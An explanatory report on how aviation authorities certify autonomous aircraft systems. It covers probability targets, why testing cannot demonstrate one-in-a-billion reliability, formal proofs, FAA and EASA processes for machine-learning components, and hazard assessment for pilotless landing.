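# Human review and formal verification in the safety certification of autonomous aircraft systems

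## Why aviation certification relies on human judgement

Certification is the process in which a public authority decides whether an aircraft's design meets the airworthiness rules. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, has to show that its design complies by writing the plans, running the analyses and tests, and submitting the results. For each rule, the authority then makes a "finding" that the evidence is good enough.

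Aviation authorities don't have the staff to look at every drawing and every line of code, so they delegate. The FAA appoints individual engineers, called designees, to make findings in its name, and it authorises some manufacturers to set up a unit of their own employees for the same purpose. These employees act for the government while being paid by the applicant. EASA approves the applicant's design organisation as a whole and then chooses which parts of the work to examine itself. Under both systems, engineers employed by the company make much of the judgement attributed to the authority.

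### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion target

The safety analysis starts with failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft or the people in it caused by one or more failures or errors. Examples are both engines stopping, or the altimeter showing the wrong height without warning. Engineers sort these conditions into five classes under the FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the worse the effect, the rarer it must be. A second scale, the assurance level, runs from A down to E and sets how rigorously the applicant must develop the system. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) reproduce the industry chart that links the two scales in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*.

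| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed frequency | Average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slight increase in crew workload | Probable | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
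| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The figure in the bottom row, one in a billion, is derived from a target of fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million flight hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. If a typical large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each kill everyone on board, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. This is not an excessive demand for one critical system among many. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of suffering even one such failure in 30 years.

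However, the FAA considers meeting the numerical target to be "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" in a design's favour. Data on how often components fail are too imprecise to support more than an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the agency considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. It also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

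Four industry standards describe the engineering work behind certification. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761A covers safety assessment, including methods for finding failure conditions and estimating their probability. DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware. SAE International publishes the first two and RTCA the others. None is legally binding, but the authorities accept them as a way to comply with the regulations.

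### Failures and errors

In certification, a failure is distinct from an error. A pump seizing or a chip burning out is a failure. The FAA defines an error as a mistake by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in development, such as a wrong requirement, a bad design or a bug in the code. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures themselves.

Probability works well for estimating the risk that parts will wear out, but badly for estimating the risk of software errors. Engineers can measure how often pumps seize, and two pumps in separate bays seldom seize in the same hour, so an analyst can multiply the two probabilities to get a very small chance that both fail. This calculation doesn't work for two computers running the same faulty program, because they will make the same mistake at the same moment.

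It makes sense to speak of a program's failure rate because its inputs arrive unpredictably. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli that set out this problem, acknowledges that software does not wear out and is either correct or incorrect. But a fault can sit in the code for years until some combination of speed, height and sensor noise triggers it, and from outside the failure looks random.

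For a simple device, engineers can still hunt down errors by testing everything. For complex or highly integrated systems the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be out of reach, either because nobody can list all the states the system can enter or because the list is too long. The applicant then turns to development assurance: planned reviews, analyses, tests and audits that together justify confidence that people have found and corrected the errors. (For software, DO-178C breaks this down into objectives, and more of them apply as the assurance level rises.)

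In the consultation on a 2016 rule proposal, Airbus objected to the treatment of assurance levels as safety objectives. EASA replied that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, for instance level A. Someone therefore judges whether the team worked with the rigour that level A demands, instead of calculating a probability of 10⁻⁹ for the program.

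### Why testing cannot reach the target

Why not simply fly the thing until the number is beyond doubt? The sum is short. Suppose that a system fails with the same small probability p in every hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−pn). A tester who has seen n clean hours wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no worse than p. For that, a system as bad as p must have had at most a 5 per cent chance of surviving the test:

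e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

With p at 10⁻⁹, the test needs three billion hours even if nothing fails. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years, and a thousand aircraft for about 340 years. If one failure occurs and the testers leave the software unchanged, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p. If they repair the software, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, must start the test again.

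For a major failure condition, where the limit is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the same formula gives 300,000 hours of testing, or about four months on a hundred test rigs. That is expensive but possible. Testing becomes impractical only when the limit is a few orders of magnitude lower.

Butler and Finelli arrive at an even longer time because they apply the 10⁻⁹ target to a ten-hour flight and calculate the expected time to the first failure. That time is ten billion hours, which is more than a million years with one unit on test and 114 years with ten thousand. They assume a constant failure rate. If the rate changed during a flight, testers would have to test more to estimate it separately for each stage.

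One solution their paper examines is to use a statistical model to extrapolate how much a program improves as testers find and repair faults. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from six experimental programs. For the model to predict the required reliability, testers would have to keep removing faults until the last one alone took between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In their example, a command and control system, the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold while the accumulated testing time grew almost twelvefold.

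Another proposal, borrowed from hardware, is to have three teams write the same program separately, run all three versions and take a vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a million million. At one execution per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ joint failures per hour, a figure reached without impractically long testing. But the calculation depends on independence, and people who work from the same specification tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli recount, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independent failures would produce. Testing cannot establish independence at the level required either, because a century of testing would probably miss a joint failure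 that occurs once in ten million hours.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, so simulated testing takes far less time. A thousand machines, each simulating flight at a thousand times real speed, would complete three billion hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible. They argue, however, that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong ever misses a wrong one. A claim of one in a billion now requires comparable trust in the test equipment, which the same test can't provide.

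### What prior evidence changes

The 3/p calculation leaves out everything people knew about the program before the test. Bayesian statistics can include it. An observer starts with a belief about the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who knows nothing beforehand and treats every rate as equally plausible. After t failure-free hours, this observer's probability that the rate lies below p is 1 − e^(−pt), which reaches 95 per cent at 3/p hours, as before. The same observer should give the system only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure.

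The next case is an observer with real prior beliefs about the program. The requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the program has been tested for a thousand hours without failure. In one example, the observer has to start by giving the program a 45.8 per cent chance of lasting a million hours for the test to raise that to 50 per cent. Most of the observer's final confidence was therefore there before the test.

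Testing can add useful confidence when a suspected fault would cause frequent failures. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure, from reviews and analysis, that a program contains no dangerous fault, and expects that any such fault would cause a failure about once in a thousand hours. A thousand hours without failure raise that confidence to 96 per cent, because a faulty program would run that long without failing only 37 per cent of the time. If the suspected fault would instead cause a failure just over once in a billion hours, raising confidence from 90 to 95 per cent takes about 750 million hours, or 85,000 years on one aircraft. Strong prior evidence has cut the original testing requirement to a quarter, but it is still impractical. An assessor who starts out 95 per cent sure meets the criterion without testing, but the claim then rests entirely on the grounds for that initial confidence.

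One possible ground for confidence is a good record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, that is about 92 per cent. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones met a target nobody could measure.

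Reviews and proofs aim to show that a system has no faults, so they are evidence for its "probability of perfection" and not for any particular failure rate above zero.

Some engineers respond to this argument by proposing to drop probabilities for design faults altogether. Others use it to defend existing practice, saying the software standard is right not to require 10⁻⁹ because nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither view. In 1993 they objected that aviation requires a very low failure probability but, because no one can prove it, accepts "some other, insufficient method of certification". They pointed to the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any additional reliability required. In 2011 they added that they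 had never proposed a single limit on the reliability that could be claimed for all software.

The argument concerns what anyone can know before a system enters service, so level A software may still be as reliable as it needs to be. Some complex products have proved extremely dependable once in wide use. But that record does not exist on the day of approval, so the authority has to rely on its confidence in other people's work.

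### What a proof establishes

Formal verification offers a different kind of evidence. It is a mathematical proof, usually produced with a software tool, that a program or a model of it has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For example, a small routine might add a pilot's pitch command to a correction from the autopilot and limit the result to between −20 and +20 degrees. The property to prove is that the output never leaves that range. If the sum is above 20, the routine returns 20. If it is below −20, the routine returns −20. Otherwise it returns the sum, which is already within the limits. These three cases cover every possible sum, so the property holds for all inputs.

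Testing cannot feasibly cover every possible input to a program that takes two 32-bit numbers. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years.

The routine in this example can satisfy the theorem and still pitch the aircraft the wrong way. Many processors wrap around when a sum grows too large to store, so two huge positive numbers add up to a negative one. If a faulty sensor delivers such numbers, the routine returns −20 instead of +20. Checking a second property, that the output never has the opposite sign to the true sum, would have exposed the fault, but somebody has to think of it. This is the difference between verification, which is checking that the product meets its requirements, and validation, which is checking that they are the right requirements.

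In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to proofs. The first was that a proof can itself contain a mistake, whether a person or a tool produced it, though they expected better techniques to reduce that problem. The second, which worried them more, was that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. By 2011 they found the tools much improved, but complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system with it in mind. Applicants may still use proofs in aviation certification, as set out in DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C.

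### Automation, autonomy and learned components

Automation means that a machine performs a task that a person used to perform, as an autopilot does when it holds a height. *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* (Rivera and Dietrich, 2020) notes that such systems have traditionally relied on the pilot as a backup. An autonomous system has no such backup, so it has to recognise when it is in trouble and bring the aircraft down safely without handing control to anyone. This directly affects the safety analysis, because an applicant can at present count on reasonable actions by the crew to contain a failure. Without a crew, some other part of the design has to contain it.

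A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. The term doesn't indicate how much authority the part has in flight. An autonomous aircraft could in principle run entirely on conventional code. Conversely, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a small level D neural network from Collins Aerospace that only suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot.

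Rivera and Dietrich overstate the difficulty of certification when they argue that current standards require the applicant to verify every output, and that this is impossible for a system whose outputs nobody can predict. The authorities already accept that complex conventional systems cannot be tested exhaustively, and a trained network need not be unpredictable in this sense. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation, and that its first approvals are to cover only learned systems. Durand and colleagues likewise restrict their method to models that always give the same output for the same input.

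Development assurance relies heavily on human review, which is much less effective for neural networks. In conventional software, an engineer can point from a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and a colleague can check the link. A neural network may contain millions of numerical parameters that no one wrote, and none of them corresponds to a requirement. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's initial policy excludes learned components from levels A and B.

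Human review depends on readable code in a way that formal proof does not. But a person must still decide whether the property being proved is the right one, and whether the range of inputs the proof covers matches real flight conditions. The question is which certification judgements a proof can replace.

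## Agreeing with the authority what evidence will count

Before anyone reviews a requirement or writes a proof, the applicant and the authority have to agree on which rules the design must meet and what evidence will show that it meets them. The authority may reject evidence it has not agreed to accept, even if that evidence is good. For conventional software, they can usually rely on DO-178C, and an applicant who wants to offer a proof can follow DO-333. Learned components have had no such standard, so each applicant has negotiated its own terms.

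### Finding where the rules do not fit

The certification basis is the list of rules that a particular design must meet. The applicant proposes the list and the authority decides it, normally starting from the rules in force on the date of the application. A company that wants to add new equipment to an existing aircraft usually applies for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to a design that already has a certificate. The list then covers the change and the parts of the aircraft it affects.

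The two sides next look for places where the rules and the design do not match. The remedy depends on the kind of mismatch.

| Mismatch | Remedy | FAA record | EASA record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adequate rule exists for a novel feature | An extra rule for this design | Special condition, prepared through an issue paper | Special condition, prepared through a certification review item |
| The design departs from the letter of a rule but is as safe | Other features make up the difference | Equivalent level of safety finding | Equivalent safety finding |
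| The rule fits, but the usual evidence does not | A new means of compliance | Issue paper | Certification review item |

The FAA wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787 because its battery rules dated from the time of lead-acid and nickel-cadmium cells.

A neural network mostly raises the problem in the bottom row. The rules require equipment to work as intended in the conditions the aircraft will meet. This requirement still makes sense for a network, but the usual evidence doesn't show that a network meets it. Software testers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can exercise every neuron in a network, so full coverage is very weak evidence that the network works as intended.

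Many regulations leave room for other evidence by letting the applicant show compliance "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", the head of the FAA. Jon Damush, chief executive of the avionics company uAvionix, called that phrase a "skeleton key" at an industry panel described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025). Applicants can also limit machine learning to a few functions, so that only those need a new kind of evidence. Jean-Guillaume Durand told the same panel that Joby Aviation, which is developing an air taxi, uses machine learning for only three functions in its autonomy software: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness.

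### Who proposes, who objects and what record results

The FAA and the applicant write an issue paper in stages. The applicant describes the unusual feature, often in a white paper. FAA engineers open the issue paper by stating the problem and its background, then add the FAA's position. The applicant replies in writing, and may agree, object or offer another method. The FAA writes a conclusion and closes the paper, which becomes part of the project's permanent record. An applicant who still disagrees can take the dispute to more senior officials, but the FAA makes the final decision. EASA's certification review item has much the same structure, with a statement of the issue, the agency's position, the applicant's position and a conclusion.

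Special conditions involve more people because they have the force of a rule for the design they cover. The FAA publishes them in the Federal Register, and both agencies normally invite public comment, so competitors, pilots' unions and foreign authorities can object. By contrast, the FAA generally keeps issue papers about a means of compliance private because they contain the applicant's technical details. The next applicant with a similar product may therefore have to argue the same points without seeing how they were resolved.

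Mathematics can make a disagreement about evidence more precise, but it cannot settle whether a kind of evidence is good enough for a rule written in ordinary English. An applicant who offers a proof has to state the property to be proved and the range of inputs it covers, so the FAA can object to either one before the work begins. That is much harder to do when the applicant promises only "extensive testing".

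### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level network

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, has taken its cruise-altitude network through the issue paper process. Collins could have built the function, called Recommended Cruise Level, with a conventional algorithm, but that would have needed much more computation.

Collins chose this function because, as its engineer Kyle Ford told the panel described by Evans, "the goal was to test the certification path itself". The function only gives advice, and the pilot decides whether to follow it, so the safety assessment put it at level D. A poor suggestion might waste fuel or give the pilot a little more work. Collins and the FAA could therefore work out what evidence a network needs without exposing flights to much risk. The conventional algorithm probably helped as well, because engineers can check the network's answers against it. They have no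 formula for checking a network that looks for other aircraft in a camera image.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins began by submitting a white paper with three main parts:

- **Design and intended use.** Collins described the network's architecture and its operational design domain, which is the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work.
- **Training.** Collins explained which data it used, how it collected and selected them, how it trained the network, and which tools and settings it chose.
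- **Results.** Collins reported tests of the trained network's accuracy and reliability, and of whether it met the criteria for the advisory function.

Discussions with the FAA took more than a year and ended in an approved issue paper (special project number SP06883WI-Q), which sets out how this evidence can show compliance for the cruise-level network. The paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not let Collins apply less rigour to the network just because it was one part of a larger piece of software.

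The FAA's agreement covers a means of compliance, which is different from approving the product. Collins still has to produce the evidence, and the FAA has to find it sufficient. Even an authorisation under a Technical Standard Order would cover only the equipment, and installing it in an aircraft would need a further approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues report neither approval. The agreement also does not extend to other networks or to higher assurance levels.

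They nevertheless conclude that the project shows that new machine-learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes". One of the three, Darren Cofer, works for Collins. The conclusion is broader than the case supports. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A and only 26 at level D. Level D does not require anyone to review the source code or to measure how much of it the tests exercise, and these are the checks that do not work on a neural network. The Collins case therefore shows that the FAA can agree on evidence for a network at level D, where the standard requires the least. It does not show what the FAA would accept in place of those checks at level C and above.

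### The American and European routes

The FAA chose to learn from applications. It began examining machine learning in about 2021, held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, and published a roadmap in 2024. In the roadmap, the FAA tells applicants to use existing processes wherever they work, start with low-criticality functions, and gain experience with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. Wes Ryan, who spent 20 years at the FAA before joining Northrop Grumman, told the panel that the agency wants industry to "help teach the regulator".

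EASA started with guidance, publishing its first AI roadmap in 2020 and a concept paper in 2021, then a second roadmap in 2023 and a second issue of the concept paper in 2024. The concept papers set out the objectives EASA expects applicants to meet, including those for "learning assurance", its adaptation of development assurance to trained components. They also classify AI systems by how people and machines share the work. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it cooperates with a person and may act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it runs with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, so a Level 1 system that only gives advice can still need a high assurance level if bad advice could cause an accident.

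In practice the two routes overlap. EASA handles early projects before its rules are finished, using special conditions and certification review items much as the FAA uses issue papers. The main difference is that in Europe a company can read the objectives before designing anything, although EASA wrote them before it had approved any learned component. In the United States, the first company in each field has to work out the requirements with the FAA, at its own expense.

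Under its guidance, EASA will at first accept only components that learn from labelled examples before installation, and none at assurance levels A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these limits to the shortage of operating experience and of accepted assurance techniques, and say that EASA will revisit them as techniques improve.

The limit falls close to the point where testing stops being practical. At level C, which corresponds to major failure conditions, an applicant could still complete the 300,000 failure-free hours of testing needed. Level B would take 30 million hours, or 34 years on a hundred test rigs. An applicant can therefore in principle measure a network's reliability at level C, but at level B the authority would have to trust the development process or a proof. EASA does not give this as its reason for the limit.

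The limit is severe for autonomous aircraft because, with no pilot to catch a mistake, many functions that now only advise the crew could contribute directly to a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. An applicant then has to use conventional software for those functions or design the aircraft so that another component contains the effects of the network's errors.

### Where the rules and the standard stand

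EASA has begun turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft adapts the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation and covers assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems.

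Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to each area of aviation, such as aircraft design or airports. Aviación al Día reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but AVweb's September report described it as a future step, and its publication is unconfirmed.

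Rules for Level 3 systems are further behind. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August and described the paper as the last one planned under its current roadmap. It is unconfirmed whether EASA has since issued a final version. A company designing a pilotless aircraft can therefore consult EASA's draft guidance, but the rules proposed so far cover only systems up to Level 2.

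A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on the standard that would do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a deliberately narrow first edition. It would cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic equipment, but only components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Applicants could not use it above level C. The committee left human factors and information security for separate documents, and reinforcement learning for a second edition. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard focuses more on how a company develops a network than on how the finished network behaves.

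The committee had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. A first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee scheduled a second for March 2026. In April 2026 the standard was still "on its Way", according to the title of a panel discussion summarised in EUROCAE (2026). The working group's undated page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. No dated source confirms that the standard has appeared.

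The delay affects EASA's rulemaking because the proposed rules state what an applicant must achieve, and the agency was counting on the standard to supply an accepted way of achieving it. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that EASA's main concern about ED-324 was whether it would arrive in time. If the rules come first, applicants will need to negotiate the means of compliance case by case.

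### What the authorities have approved

Garmin Autoland, the most autonomous function in routine civil service, lands an aircraft when the pilot cannot. The FAA first approved it in 2020, on a single-engine Piper. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can activate automatically. It chooses an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. Garmin built it with conventional software and no learned component, so the evidence could come from following existing standards.

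Garmin's automatic landing system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system activated automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Only two pilots were on board. The operator said that both had put on oxygen masks and could still fly, but chose to leave the system in control because of the bad weather and mountainous terrain. The landing showed that the system works in an emergency, but not in the kind Garmin mainly designed it for, where nobody on board can fly.

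Autoland also has an easier reliability target than a system that flies every trip, because it is needed only in rare emergencies. Suppose that a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours and that the system fails in one landing out of a thousand. Together, these would cause an accident about once in a billion hours, mostly because the emergency is so rare. Engineers have to assess false activations separately.

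The leading candidate for the first approval of a learned component is a traffic-detection system from Daedalean, a Swiss company. It uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft and point them out to the pilot. AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean was seeking level C approval for two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, and that the FAA and EASA were reviewing them concurrently. In another article on the helicopter version, AIN (2025) reported that, according to Daedalean, both agencies were willing to treat the project as a test case.

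The expected certification date has moved repeatedly. Daedalean applied in December 2021, and its roadmap showed certification in 2023. The roadmap also showed the company moving up to level B in 2024 with a system that would land the aircraft in an emergency, which EASA's limit now rules out. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025 as the expected date for traffic detection. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that the agency's framework would make a first Level 1 certification possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). According to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Soudain said that EASA might certify a traffic-detection system early in 2026.

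No available report confirms that it did. In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its recent work on AI and mentioned no such approval. This suggests that it had given none, although the list covered publications and research, not individual certificates. In January 2026, Destinus (2026), a company with defence and civil businesses, announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and would continue its civil work.

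In July 2026 EASA approved a system for Embraer's E2 jets that warns pilots when the aircraft is likely to run off the end of the runway. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had suggested that the first AI applications might come in systems of this type, but there is no reason to count this one as a learned system. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) describes algorithms that compare the available runway with the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking ability, and mentions no machine learning.

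### What late agreement costs

A company that develops conventional software before discussing the evidence with the authority can often fix gaps afterwards, although this is expensive. Its engineers can write missing requirements or run further tests on the same program. With a learned component, the training data are part of the evidence. Durand told the panel that an applicant must prove that its data represent the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet. If the authority examines a finished traffic detector and finds that the training data include too few images with a low winter sun, the company has to fly again, label the new images and retrain the network. Retraining changes the network's parameters, so the company must also repeat tests that the old version had passed, and any proof about the old parameters no longer applies.

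The flying alone can take a lot of work. Damush said that Iris Automation, where an earlier detection system began, flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its algorithms. Hardware changes can also add work. If a company changes the processor that runs the network, EASA's guidance requires it to analyse the effects and work out which objectives it must meet again.

Delay can also change the rules that apply. An application to the FAA is valid for five years for a large aeroplane and three years for most other aircraft. An applicant who runs out of time has to apply again or seek an extension, and may have to meet rules that came into force in the meantime.

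Dealing with two authorities adds risk, because evidence that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. Warwick writes in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation* that the American and European rules are difficult to align because the two rulemaking processes are very different. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated certification would raise costs so much that companies would probably give up on machine learning. They give no figures, and all three work for manufacturers that would benefit from a single process, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They propose joint pilot projects, issue papers that both agencies accept and wider use of the existing agreement under which each recognises the other's findings. In the meantime, they advise companies to design for whichever authority's requirement is stricter.

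In its September 2026 paper, EASA recommends early technical discussions to "avoid late surprises". It suggests that authorities ask what the system is for and what it should not do, where its data came from, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and who remains responsible when the system acts alone. These discussions are non-binding, so either side can still change its position. The applicant has a more reliable basis for planning only when the authority records its conclusion in an issue paper or a certification review item. A company that starts collecting data before then cannot be sure the authority will accept it.

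## Identifying hazards and judging their severity

After agreeing with the authority on rules and evidence, the applicant works out what could go wrong and how bad it would be. The main tool is the functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each aircraft function can fail and gives each failure a severity class. Engineers start it early, when they know what the system must do but not which parts will do it. Every later target depends on these classes, so if one is too low, engineers can meet all the targets and still build a dangerous aircraft. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

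### How the assessment works

For a system that lands an aircraft automatically, the steps would look like this:

1. Engineers list what the system does. It steers the aircraft down to the runway, levels it off before touchdown and keeps it straight on the ground.
2. For each function, they ask how it can fail. It can stop with a warning, stop without one, give wrong commands, or start when nobody wants it.
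3. They repeat the question for each phase of flight, because a failure at 50 feet in fog matters more than the same failure at 1,000 feet in clear air.
4. They judge the effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers, and assign a severity class.
5. They turn each class into requirements: a maximum probability, an assurance level and often a particular feature, such as a second sensor, a warning or a crew procedure.

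Other analyses then check the design against those requirements. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes two of them in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019). In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start with each possible failure and work out its consequences. In a fault tree, they start with a dangerous event and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

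Engineers use the fault tree to calculate probabilities. Suppose the event is a complete loss of landing guidance, and each guidance channel fails once in 10,000 hours. If the channels fail independently, the chance of losing two in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, which is ten times too high for a catastrophic failure condition. Adding a third channel lowers the chance of losing them all to 10⁻¹². But if all three share a power supply that fails once in ten million hours, the total is 10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁷, or about 10⁻⁷. The third channel then barely reduces the risk, and the engineers need to give the channels separate power supplies.

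A fault tree contains only the branches that someone thought to include, and no calculation can show that a list of hazards is complete. Severity is also a judgement, which engineers and test pilots make from experience, sometimes after trying the failure in a simulator.

The least visible judgement is about how the pilot will respond to a failure. Because the FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, the fault tree has no branch for a pilot who responds badly. Analysts assume that the pilot responds correctly, and they choose a lower severity class for that reason. If a failure would destroy the aircraft unless the pilot reacts, and analysts rate it major because they expect a reaction, it may occur once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion flight hours, pilots could respond wrongly to no more than one in 10,000 such failures.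 According to the NTSB, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

### Automatic landing with and without a pilot

The table shows how the severity of a landing failure can change when nobody aboard can take over. The classes are illustrative, and an applicant would have to justify them for a particular aircraft.

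| Failure | A pilot can take over | Nobody aboard can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance stops with a warning at 1,000 feet in clear weather | Minor: the pilot lands by hand or climbs away | Catastrophic, unless another system takes over |
| Guidance drifts sideways without warning at 500 feet in clear weather | Major: the pilot sees the runway move off centre and corrects | Catastrophic |
| Guidance drifts sideways without warning at 50 feet in fog | Catastrophic: the pilot has neither the view nor the time to correct | Catastrophic |

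Removing the pilot makes no difference in the last case, because the pilot could not have helped. This is why airliners that land themselves in fog already need landing guidance of the highest assurance level.

The first case changes most. Previously, the failure could occur about once in a thousand hours, and level D software was enough. The limit is now once in a billion hours, a million times stricter, and the software must meet level A. A single channel is no longer acceptable, however reliable, because no single failure may lead to catastrophe. A warning light is useless because nobody can act on it. The system has to detect its own fault and switch to another source of guidance, and the applicant has to show that the detection and switching work.

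When two independent parts would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, ARP4754B, the standard for developing aircraft systems, lets the applicant develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. A neural network that finds the runway could therefore in principle be developed to level C if it worked alongside a conventional level A system, but EASA's initial policy would not let it do the job alone.

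Removing the pilot also lengthens the list of functions to assess for hazards. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) examined how two pilots work together and identified the tasks that automation would take over from one of them. Their requirements include monitoring instruments and weather, talking to air traffic control, troubleshooting and working through checklists. The crew handles many of these tasks in a conventional aircraft, so no equipment supplier has to consider how they might fail.

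A proof can help once somebody has written such a task down. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu did this for a US Navy helicopter choosing where to land on unprepared ground. Navy pilots check the site's size and slope, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the available engine power. Costello and Xu interviewed senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders, turned the procedure into requirements, and examined a specification of it with PVS, a theorem-proving tool. From this they developed a protocol that lets the controller choose its own landing site as long as it stays within set limits, and makes it revert to predetermined behaviour if it reaches one.

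Four naval officers agreed that the protocol adequately modelled a qualified pilot on this task, provided its assumptions were valid. Costello and Xu acknowledge that those assumptions involve judgement calls. A proof can show that the controller never accepts a site it has measured as too small, but not that it measures sites correctly. In the navy, a commanding officer also qualifies a pilot partly on trust that the pilot will cope when things don't go to plan, and a list of known conditions can't fully replace that judgement.

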